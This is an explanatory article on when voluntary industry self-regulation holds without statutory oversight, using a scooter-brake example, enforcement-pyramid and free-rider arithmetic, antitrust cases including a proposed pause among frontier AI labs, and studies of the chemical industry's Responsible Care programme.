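# When private industry self-regulation holds without statutory oversight

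## What is industry self-regulation, and what does it mean for it to hold?

In industry self-regulation, firms rather than a government write the rules for their own conduct, check whether they follow them and deal with breaches. This is common: advertisers in many countries run boards that hear complaints about advertisements, the video-game industry rates its own products by age, and toy makers wrote the first toy safety standard in 1976, decades before a US federal agency made it compulsory. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, drew on 23 schemes for *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015). Companies had often started such schemes to avoid legislation, which can cost them more and be less flexible, and governments liked them partly because industry takes on some of the burden of monitoring.

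In the narrow sense, industry self-regulation means rules that firms write, monitor and enforce themselves, alone or through an industry body, with no statute requiring them. The OECD's definition also includes schemes that the law requires firms to join, which makes it less useful for studying whether rules survive without a statute.

### From one firm's promise to a licence

In *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation*, the legal scholar Colin Scott follows a standard division of any regulatory regime into three parts: rules, a way to detect departures from them, and a way to change the behaviour that departs. The main arrangements can be sorted by who does each job.

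| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who monitors | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's policy | The firm | The firm | The firm's managers |
| Industry code | Several firms together | Each firm, or their trade association | The association, up to expulsion |
| Industry code with external audit | Several firms together | An auditor the firms do not control | The association, up to expulsion |
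| Co-regulation | Industry, with government approval | An industry body, with a regulator behind it | The industry body first, then the regulator |
| Statute with licensing | Legislature and regulator | Public inspectors | Regulator and courts, up to loss of the licence |

Suppose four companies rent out electric scooters in a city, and failing brakes have injured some riders. One company announces that it will test the brakes on every scooter every thirty days and pull any that fail. Its own mechanics run the tests, its own managers decide what to do about a depot that falls behind, and a new chief executive could drop the policy at any time. Lawyers often would not call this self-regulation. Ogus (1997) notes in *Self-Regulation* that in legal usage the "self" implies some collective constraint on the members of a group.

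Self-regulation becomes collective when the trade association turns the thirty-day test into an industry code, a written set of rules that several firms publicly agree to follow. Each company now reports its results to the association, which can warn a member, fine it if the members have agreed to fines, or expel it. Scott argues that the harm from expulsion depends on how much the members need to belong. Expulsion is serious if hotels and railway stations give parking space only to members, but if nobody asks about membership, the association needs its members more than they need it and will punish them lightly. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, adds that a firm facing punishment can leave, and that antitrust law stops the remaining firms from boycotting it.

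Suppose the association then hires outside engineers to test scooters taken off the street at random. This external audit gives the association better information but does not change who imposes penalties. Under co-regulation, the city council approves the code and gains the power to enforce it. Australian broadcasting works roughly this way, according to *Regulatory forms* by the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC): industry groups write the codes on programme content under a 1992 act, and a public regulator monitors them and handles complaints the industry has not resolved. In the last arrangement, a statute sets the brake standard, inspectors can enter any depot, and no company may rent out a scooter without a licence.

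People often use "audit", "accreditation" and "licence" loosely, but they mean different things. An external audit checks a firm's conduct against stated rules, for instance whether the company tested the scooters it said it tested. Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that an organisation meets a technical standard. It might show that a workshop can measure braking distance properly, but the workshop could still leave half the fleet untested. A licence is legal permission to do the activity at all, which an authority can refuse or withdraw. A statute may require any or none of these, and if it funds no inspectors, it can leave firms monitoring themselves much as they did before.

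Ogus uses separate scales for how independent the rule-makers are of government and how much legal force the rules have, a distinction that a single scale hides. A trade association can write a code with no official involvement and still bind its members by contract, and a minister can approve a code that nobody has to follow. Mixed cases are common in financial services, where the OECD found that some governments make membership of an industry scheme a condition of the operating licence.

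### Four parts of holding

A rule can hold in four separate senses:

1. Firms adopt it. They sign, and the signatories cover most of the market.
2. Firms comply with it. The tests happen, and the scooters that fail come off the street.
3. Firms keep it when it becomes costly, for example when a fifth of the fleet fails on the weekend of a festival and a competitor has scooters to spare.
4. The harm falls. Fewer riders get hurt than would have without the rule.

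The OECD lists similar conditions for success: the strength of the commitments, how much of the industry they cover, whether participants adhere to them, and what happens to those who do not. Coverage and adherence correspond to adoption and compliance. Strength and consequences are better read as causes, because they make a rule more likely to survive pressure and do some good. The OECD's cases cannot show how much each condition matters, because nobody had independently evaluated most of them and the collection left out areas where self-regulation had not worked.

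Passing the first part says surprisingly little about the last. Suppose three of the four scooter companies sign, and together they run half the city's scooters. They carry out four-fifths of the tests they promised. Faulty brakes cause a tenth of all injuries, and potholes, speed and drink cause the rest. If injuries are spread evenly across the companies' scooters, and every completed test prevents every brake failure, the code removes

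0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04

or 4% of injuries. The association can meanwhile announce, truthfully, that 75% of companies have signed. And if injuries that year fall by a fifth because the city mended its roads, the code will look far better than it was, which is why the fourth part needs a comparison with firms or places outside the code.

The arithmetic assumes that firms act in good faith, but codes can also fail because firms water down the rule until everyone can sign it, or because some firms sign and then do little. The OECD recounts that British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, and that a government survey of consumers the next year concluded the lenders were not fully following them. A subtler problem is adverse selection, where the worst performers tend to join a scheme because its label is worth most to them. Lenox reports that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible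 Care, the American chemical industry's environmental programme, and that members cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members did. In its first decade, the programme let firms monitor themselves and expelled none of them.

The third part is the hardest to observe because it is tested only when following the rule would hurt the company. A company with spare scooters all winter loses nothing by pulling the faulty ones, so its perfect winter record is weak evidence of what it will do in July, when it may need every scooter. Years of compliance with an easy rule may reflect commitment, or may show only that the firm would have done the same without the rule.

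### The law behind a voluntary code

Statutory oversight is supervision by a public body with legal power to demand information, inspect, order changes or punish. An industry without it is usually still subject to law. Many voluntary codes have a legal backstop, a looser arrangement in which a regulator can step in or a law can be applied if the industry's own rules fail, even if this rarely happens.

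Where no statute covers an industry's own rules, the closest applicable law is usually consumer-protection law. If a scooter company advertises monthly brake tests and does not do them, it has misled its customers, and a regulator may be able to pursue the false claim without any law about scooter brakes. *Being Held to One's Given Word* (Leyens, 2018) traces the underlying idea to the English legal commentator William Blackstone, who described a professional who hangs a sign over the door and must then meet the expectations it raises. Modern law sometimes builds on this idea deliberately. Companies listed on stock exchanges in the European Union must state each year whether they comply with a code of conduct that is not itself a statute, a technique that lawyers call "comply or explain". In the United States, two self-regulatory advertising programmes refer companies that ignore their recommendations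 to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, which then reviews the case.

If an injured rider sues a company, the company can cite the industry code in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. Lenox points out that this protection from liability helps most the firms that are most likely to cause harm, so it gives them a reason to sign the code but little reason to improve.

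The prospect of a future law can also influence self-regulation. In 2010 the US telecommunications regulator proposed rules against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large phone bill. It put them on hold after the wireless industry's association moved to revise its own code, but reserved the right to act if companies did not comply. Three Australian internet providers agreed to block a list of child-abuse web addresses while their government was planning to make filtering mandatory. The ALRC classes this as "quasi-regulation", meaning that government influences firms without formally regulating them. The Australian Treasury's *Types of self-regulation in consumer markets in Australia* counts even a perceived threat of regulation among the reasons codes appear.

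In a survey of research on advertising and commodity exchanges, Ogus found that industry bodies began to enforce aggressively only when they saw a threat of public intervention. So a code that held while a regulator could intervene is poor evidence that a similar code would hold without one. Ogus also doubts that the threat is always credible, given the cost of intervention. An apparent success is therefore easier to judge if we know who could have intervened and whether the firms believed they would.

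### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known account of how a backstop can work without constant use. It proposes that regulators should have a graded series of responses, drawn as an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it escalates through a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution and suspension of the firm's licence, and finally revokes the licence. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, most of which is persuasion. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) stresses that the regulator also returns to milder responses once the firm reforms.

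A regulator needs many steps of enforcement because firms can work out that it will not use a single very large penalty. If the council's only power is to ban a scooter company outright, it will not do so over a dozen late brake tests, and the company knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator that can only take a television station off the air. Having many steps also makes stalling less profitable. A firm that negotiates for a year saves a year of compliance costs and may settle for less at the end, but the saving disappears if delay brings more inspections and bigger fines.

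They drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base. Above it is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm must write its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them where the firm fails to. Next comes ordinary command regulation with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and at the top is the same regulation with automatic punishment. Most importantly, they argue that a believable threat of moving up the pyramid gives firms a reason to make the lower level work. It also gives trade associations a reason to press members who free-ride, benefiting from other firms' restraint without restraining themselves. On this view, removing the top of the pyramid would reduce self-regulation.

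Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence for this was suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, one cluster had enormous powers, such as closing an insurer or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and acknowledged that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never punishes may oversee a well-behaved industry or may have grown too close to a bad one, and the number of prosecutions would be the same in both cases. Braithwaite takes the second possibility seriously, arguing that money will capture and corrupt regulation without third parties in the process (*Responsive regulation*).

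Starting at the bottom of the pyramid is also a problem for an industry whose first serious failure might be very large, because escalation takes time and each step up comes only after something has gone wrong. Braithwaite keeps the presumption in favour of dialogue even for safety breaches at a nuclear plant, though compelling reasons can override it. He would move a manager who lacks the competence to comply out of the job, and would revoke a company's licence if its whole management system were not up to the task. Australian government guidance, which the ALRC summarises in *Factors in determining regulatory form*, sorts problems by risk instead. It points towards direct regulation where the risk or impact is high, and allows self-regulation where both are low. The two approaches can coexist, because the guidance concerns which form of rule to choose and the nuclear example concerns how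 to enforce one, but they conflict when an industry's first failure could be that large.

Fast growth makes this harder. New companies enter the market without having signed the code, and rules become outdated. AI laws set thresholds by the computing power used to train a model, but Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that capability increasingly comes from what happens after training. Firms also know more about their own products than regulators do. This is one of Ogus's arguments for letting an industry body write the rules, but it is equally a reason why outsiders struggle to tell whether firms are following them.

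## Why would competing firms keep rules that no law imposes?

A firm that pays for a precaution its rivals skip has higher costs than they do. Lenox concludes that goodwill alone rarely sustains self-regulation, because shareholders tend to replace generous managers, or competitors undercut their firms. Firms that keep a costly rule usually expect something in return, such as a better reputation for the whole industry, avoiding a new law, or continued business with a buyer, insurer or platform. Professional norms can also lead people to follow a rule whether or not it is profitable.

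### Reputation as a commons

Customers, journalists and regulators often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one firm lowers their opinion of the whole industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare this shared reputation to a fishing ground, which every boat depends on and any boat can damage. They cite earlier research in which recalls by Ford or Chrysler hurt General Motors' share price more than the recalling company's own.

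One study followed 735 US firms with chemical operations through 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. The 92 exclude the worst chemical accident on record, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% within five days. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%, and once the American industry had launched its Responsible Care programme, it was negligible.

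The jump after Bhopal suggests that firms suffer for each other's accidents and that a disaster makes this worse, although only 4% of the observations predate Bhopal. The later fall is harder to interpret because a before-and-after comparison within one industry cannot rule out other changes around 1989. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded and found no sign of it. Investors may also have worried less without the plants becoming any safer. The benefit appeared when the accident was at a member firm, and Barnett and King suggest that openness with neighbours and quick communication produced it. A shared reputation therefore gives firms a reason to act together, but public relations may be the cheapest way to protect it.

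### Ten scooter companies

Suppose ten companies rent out scooters around the country, and riders cannot tell them apart. A fatal brake failure at any one of them frightens riders everywhere and costs each company $100,000. Proper brake testing costs a company $10,000 a year and cuts its yearly chance of a fatal accident by two percentage points.

Testing costs 10 and saves the company that pays for it 0.02 × 100 = 2 a year. It also saves each of the other nine companies 2, so the industry saves 20, but no company would pay 10 to save 2 itself.

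If *m* companies test, all ten save 2*m*, and the companies that test also pay 10. Compared with a world where nobody tests:

| Companies that test | Yearly gain to each company that tests | Yearly gain to each company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 9 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | none left |

When *m* companies test, each of them gains 2*m* − 10, so members benefit from the code only if more than five of them test. If all ten test, each gains 10. But a company that quietly stops while the other nine continue gains 18. It saves 10 in testing costs and loses 2 in protection, so stopping leaves it 8 better off however many others test.

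The code can survive some free-riding. Lenox points to theoretical work in which the fear of collapse keeps some firms in. With six members, each gains 2. If one leaves, the remaining five break even and have no reason to continue, so the firm that left ends up with nothing. The six therefore stay, while the four outsiders gain 12 each. A seventh firm would not join, because its gain would fall from 12 to 4.

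A company with more to lose may act alone. If an accident anywhere would cost it 500, testing saves it 0.02 × 500 = 10 and pays for itself. Lenox saw something similar in the chemical industry, where large, specialised firms such as Dow and DuPont supported the common programme while smaller or less specialised firms did not join.

The companies also deal with each other year after year, so they can threaten to stop testing if anyone cheats. Let δ be the weight a company puts on next year's money compared with this year's. Testing for ever, while everyone else does, is worth

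10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

A company that cheats gains 18 a year for the *k* years before the others notice, and nothing after that. This is worth

18(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ)

Testing is at least as good as cheating when 10 ≥ 18(1 − δᵏ), which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 4/9. A patient company with δ = 0.9 keeps testing as long as the others would notice cheating within seven years, but with δ = 0.7 they would have to notice within two years.

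Ending all cooperation is a crude punishment, because ten companies stop testing when one does, and riders are less safe. Penalising only the cheat would be better. If cheating brings a penalty *S* with probability *p* each year, the penalty deters cheating when *pS* ≥ 8. An association that catches one cheat in ten therefore needs a penalty of 80, eight times what a year's testing costs.

### Heading off a law

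One possible penalty is legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. People who want a law must spend time and money organising and lobbying for it. If an industry restrains itself enough, the extra protection a law would bring is no longer worth that effort, so they do not lobby. The firms avoid a stricter rule, and the public gets some protection without a campaign. The paper gives conditions under which both sides are better off.

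They also studied toxic chemical releases in the United States and found that emissions fell more where conservation groups had more members, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This fits the theory, though places with many conservationists may differ in other ways, such as how much factory owners there worry about their neighbours. The theory also implies that a weak code may be enough to prevent legislation where the affected people are hard to organise.

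Pre-emption has its own free-rider problem, because a law would apply to every company. Suppose a brake-testing statute would cost each scooter company 30 a year, and full compliance with the code cuts the chance of the statute passing from 50% to 10%. Pre-emption is then worth 0.4 × 30 = 12 a year to each company. If every company's testing contributes equally, a lone defector loses only a tenth of this, 1.2, and gains 8 by stopping. But if the transport minister will respond to a single company's cheating by letting the chance of a statute return to 50%, the defector loses the whole 12 and is better off testing. The threat of a law therefore works best when it depends on each firm's conduct.

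### Buyers, insurers, platforms and professions

An insurer can raise the price for one company at a time. If it inspects the brake records and charges an extra 9 a year to any company that skips tests, the company no longer gains by skipping them. A large buyer or a platform has similar power if firms cannot easily do without it. Shops and console makers, for example, use this power when they refuse to carry unrated video games.

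This works only if the insurer knows which company deserves the higher price. Barnett and King quote a 1985 report saying that after Bhopal, underwriters turned against any operation involving chemicals, even those that posed no danger to the public. Treating every firm alike encourages firms to lobby together but doesn't reward any of them for checking that their own equipment is safe.

Membership of a code can help outsiders tell good performers from poor ones, but only under demanding conditions, which Barnett and King take from the economics of signalling. Joining must be too expensive for poor performers, and good performers must gain more than they spend. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must certify compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Lenox notes that if outsiders already have good information, careful firms have their own reasons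 to behave well and the industry hardly needs a collective code. A government can therefore help by publishing data on each firm, as the US government does with its inventory of toxic emissions. Even a well-informed insurer cares mainly about the claims it may have to pay, so it does little to prevent harm for which nobody can sue.

Professional norms may lead a mechanic to refuse to sign a false brake record, because she would be ashamed to or because other mechanics would hear of it and stop trusting her. Some sociologists argue that regular contact within an industry can build such norms without formal penalties. Lenox is sceptical, because informal pressure did not keep poor performers out of Responsible Care. Norms may still matter where the same professionals keep meeting and can judge each other's work, but they help little if an employer stops giving its mechanics time to run the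 tests.

### How a code comes apart

Seven years is probably too short to catch a cheat if the other companies can only watch for accidents. Suppose a company that tests its brakes has a 3% chance of a fatal accident each year, and one that doesn't has a 5% chance. The cheat will go 20 years on average before its first accident, and even then the accident proves little, because an honest company has one about every 33 years. For the code to work, someone has to inspect the brakes.

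Adverse selection can fill the code with companies that have bad safety records. Suppose the code's label cuts a company's yearly legal costs by 3 if its safety record is good and by 9 if it is bad, and membership costs 4. If nobody checks, the company with the bad record joins, skips the tests and gains 5, while the company with the good record stays out. With effective checks, the company with the bad record would also have to pay the net cost of testing, 8, and would lose 3 by joining. The label could then become worth more to companies with good records, because customers would have a reason to trust it. Lenox adds that a firm may join with honest intentions but reduce its efforts later, once the label protects it.

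New companies can wipe out the code's benefits even if every member complies. Each newcomer that skips testing has a 5% yearly chance of an accident that costs every company 100, so it costs each existing company an average of 5 a year. Two such newcomers cancel the gain of 10 from the code. They also save 10 a year on testing, which lets them charge less.

In a crowded market, an existing company may also doubt that it will survive long enough to benefit from restraint. If it values next year's money at 0.95 of this year's and gives itself a 75% chance of still being in business then, its δ is about 0.71, and cheating is profitable unless the others would notice within two years. Growth can encourage restraint, because a company that expects the market to be five times larger in a few years has more to lose from a scandal now.

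### What the arithmetic leaves out

The most serious omission from the figure of 100 is the harm to riders and their families, since it counts only what a scooter company loses from an accident. Suppose each fatal accident does them 5,000 of harm, and a different test costs 25 and again cuts the risk by 0.02. The test would prevent 100 of harm to them a year but save the industry only 20, so the industry would turn it down even if all ten companies could bind themselves perfectly. Solving the free-rider problem gets an industry to do what is good for the industry, which may be much less than the public wants.

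The model also assumes that the rule is fixed in advance, although in practice members can weaken it. It assumes that an accident hurts every firm equally, although a rival may sometimes gain customers from the company that had the accident. It assumes that the benefit of the precaution is known, which is rarely true of a new technology. And it assumes that the industry survives each accident and can adjust, which may be false if the first accident is very large.

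### Antitrust and private punishment

Some communities have severely punished members who broke their rules. Lenox mentions medieval merchants who expelled traders from fairs for breaking agreements, and New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished. Modern companies cannot legally destroy a rival's property, and both fines and boycotts can raise antitrust concerns.

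The leading American example is a guild of 176 garment makers that tried in the 1930s to stop other manufacturers from copying its members' dress designs. It sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran its own tribunals, audited its members' books and fined those who broke its rules, $1,500 in one case. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed up to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the threatened boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the US Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the scheme, which it called "in reality an extra-governmental agency". The Court also held that the commission could refuse to hear evidence that the guild's methods were reasonable.

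A court might be more lenient with a narrow safety code, because the guild was attacking cheaper competition and also regulated discounts and sale days. But the guild had built much of what the scooter companies would need to raise *p* and *S*: inspections, audits, hearings, fines and a way to reach outsiders. Members also had to reveal the details of their business to the guild, and the Court counted even that against it.

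A safety argument may not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ethics code's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad and dangerous engineering. As Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they ordinarily skip this step and condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output.

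Felstead applies this to a proposal that the companies building the most capable AI models pause together when a model shows dangerous abilities. If each company decides for itself, it makes no agreement and runs little legal risk, but it has little reason to expect rivals to follow. A formal agreement to pause risks being ruled automatically illegal as a limit on output. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor that can trigger pauses. This is easier to defend, but it still ties one company's output to another's test results. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make the pause work are also the evidence of an unlawful agreement.

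This became a live dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The same month, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown, as reported in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

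Separating information-sharing from limits on output removes much of the disagreement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the federal antitrust agencies accepted properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats between companies. A similar approach could cover warnings about dangerous model behaviour, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. Companies now have less general guidance, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026) and did not ask for comments on new ones until February 2026.

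Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop at defined thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. An insurer or buyer that decides on its own to drop a careless firm also avoids most of the risk of conspiracy, because it has made no agreement with the firm's competitors. In both cases, someone outside the group of rivals enforces the rules.

### Seven candidate conditions

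Andrew King compared several industry programmes and argues that they need credible sanctions, well-informed outsiders, transparency and third-party verification (reported in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*). The scooter example and the antitrust cases suggest a few more conditions. All of these are hypotheses, and a voluntary code may survive without some of them.

1. **Breaches are visible.** Someone can see a skipped test directly, well before an accident reveals it.
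2. **Someone the firm cannot do without can punish it.** An insurer, a dominant buyer or a platform can impose a large enough penalty, and can do so without an agreement among competitors.
3. **Members are few and stable.** Each firm's conduct matters to the others, newcomers do not undercut the code, and members expect to be in business long enough to value its benefits.
4. **The firm itself suffers from the harm.** The more of the damage falls on the firm that causes it, the less it needs anyone else to make it careful.
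5. **A law is a credible threat.** Firms believe that a breach would bring legislation or enforcement, and that their own conduct affects whether it does.
6. **Someone independent can revise the rules.** Otherwise members can weaken a rule when it starts to cost them money, or leave it alone after the technology has changed.
7. **Failures are small enough to learn from.** The industry can have an accident, find the cause and tighten the rule before anything much worse happens.

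## Do industry safety programmes change what firms do?

Researchers rarely have records of the same harm at firms inside and outside a voluntary programme, but the American chemical industry is an exception. Since 1987 its larger plants have had to report releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, and employers must report serious accidents to the federal workplace-safety regulator. Both duties apply whether or not a plant's owner belongs to Responsible Care, the programme the industry's main trade association adopted in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster.

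### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, transport, workers' health and relations with neighbours. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no target. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

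Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described its approach to slow members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A firm could therefore comply with the code while polluting nearly as much as before, so researchers have to measure the pollution itself.

### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They gave a chemical more weight the smaller the spill a firm had to report, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry.

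Members were better known, larger and more specialised than non-members, and dirtier for their size and line of business. The dirtiness is weak evidence of adverse selection, because many members had probably not joined for the programme's label. The association dates from 1872, and it imposed Responsible Care on the firms that already belonged to it. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, because they knew what they were joining. They too were dirtier than firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

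Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because the effect of membership could be estimated only from the few firms that joined or left.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. They suggest that Responsible Care may have had a greater effect on non-members than on members, perhaps by turning public attention towards them. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect.

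### What a defender of the programme can say

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the study. Members improved slowly even though they started out dirtier than similar firms. Their dirtier start counts against the defence that they had already made the cheap cuts, which should have left them cleaner than those firms.

Better reporting by members could explain both findings. The emissions figures come from the firms themselves, and King and Lenox accept that members may have measured their pollution more carefully or reported more of it. Such firms would look dirty in 1990 and would have less room to improve than their figures implied. This is a reasonable objection to the finding that members did worse, but it doesn't show that they did better. Comparing each firm with itself should also remove the effect of any reporting habit that stayed the same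 from year to year.

Toxic emissions were also only one of the areas the codes covered. Members might have transported chemicals more safely or planned better for emergencies without any change in their emissions figures.

### Correcting for the choice to join

Firms choose whether to join, which can bias comparisons between members and non-members in either direction. A programme can look more effective than it is if it attracts firms that already planned to cut pollution and so have little extra to do as members, and less effective if it attracts firms that find pollution hard to cut and want the good publicity.

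Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. One of their methods relies on the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If local pressure on a New Jersey plant leads Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, Dow's Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Pollution at the Louisiana plant should then fall if the programme works. For companies with a single plant, they used other predictors of membership, such as whether the firm belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

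Pollution fell faster among members of the programme than among non-members, but the advantage disappeared once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger allowed for plant size, line of business, past pollution and the choice to join. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year among members and by 2.6% a year among non-members. Members started from a higher level, though, and reductions at a few very dirty plants can lower an average quickly. After the adjustments, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of membership ran from a 2% reduction in pollution per employee to a 12% increase. The version of their paper published in 2013, which covered more plants, estimated that membership raised pollution by about 16%.

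The method makes the questionable assumption that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it clean up in Louisiana. Firms do share good practice between their plants. But in this example the mistake would make the programme look more effective than it was, since the Louisiana plant would get cleaner for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. A bigger weakness is that nobody publishes each plant's output, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the number of employees instead. A plant that replaces workers with machines then looks dirtier even if it pollutes no more. They tried other measures and still found no reduction, so the evidence that the early programme failed to cut pollution is fairly strong. The evidence that it increased pollution is weaker, because that result depends on which version of the analysis is used.

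### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists found something different for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used records from 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted work accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, reports that member plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants. But members also ran different kinds of plant, so the two economists again looked for a reason to join that was unrelated to accidents. Federal law was already forcing some firms to cut certain hazardous air pollutants. Those firms could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, because they already had to do much of what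 its pollution code required. Equipment that cleans chimney emissions should not stop a tank from exploding, so any safety difference that followed from this kind of membership probably came from the programme.

Their model gives these rates for member plants, per 100 plants a year:

| Type of accident | With the programme | Without the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.32 | 4.31 |
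| Accidents from chemical processes or breaches related to the codes | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.50 | 1.10 |

According to the first row, membership prevented about 3 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. That is a remarkably large effect for a programme with no penalties, and there are good reasons to doubt its size. It implies that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. The second row is a bigger problem. It covers only a subset of serious accidents, yet the model's estimate without the programme is higher for that subset (6.70) than for all serious accidents (4.31), which is impossible. The data included only 304 accidents, which is few for such a complicated model. The overall effect was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

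Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants a year. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the estimate implies a fall of roughly 30% from the 2.25 expected without the programme. This is a more plausible effect and still a worthwhile one, but matching cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

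The benefit may also have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other firms later caught up. So Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in the 1990s, but the number is uncertain.

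### Why safety might improve when pollution does not

An explosion kills a firm's own workers, destroys its equipment and raises its insurance costs, whereas legal emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, who may never trace an illness back to it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that several of the chemicals in the pollution data were not regulated, so a firm often gained nothing by releasing less of them.

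Cutting pollution also tends to cost more than improving safety, because it usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process. Safety can improve when managers focus on it more, and Responsible Care was well suited to getting their attention. Chief executives signed the yearly reports and attended regional meetings, where those from leading firms pressed those from lagging firms to improve. Plants had to audit their own safety, and workers had reason to cooperate because they were the ones at risk of injury.

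On this explanation, the programme helped firms do something that was already in their interest but busy managers had neglected. It did much less where a firm would have had to spend money for other people's benefit. This fits the hypothesis that self-regulation holds better when the firm itself suffers from the harm, but it isn't a clean test, because the two results come from different statistical methods and the accident result is less reliable.

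The pollution result also suggests that making information public is not enough. Anyone could look up how much a member's plant released, but the code set no target to judge that figure against. King and Lenox needed a large matching exercise to compare plants fairly, which few neighbours or journalists would attempt. Yet the programme seems to have reassured investors, as Barnett and King found smaller share-price losses.

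### Sending in outside auditors

Responsible Care members did not always keep even the commitments that outsiders could check by telephone. The programme required them to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation, called 192 member plants with nine questions about those policies. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information.

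In 2002 the association approved certification by independent auditors. Members had to start obtaining it in 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. The auditors certify a firm's management system, meaning its procedures for setting goals, checking progress and correcting mistakes. A firm with high emissions can therefore pass if its management system is good.

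The certification requirement applied to members but not to other firms, so researchers can compare how each group changed after 2005. If accidents fell by the same amount in both groups, certification probably made no difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made this comparison for 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

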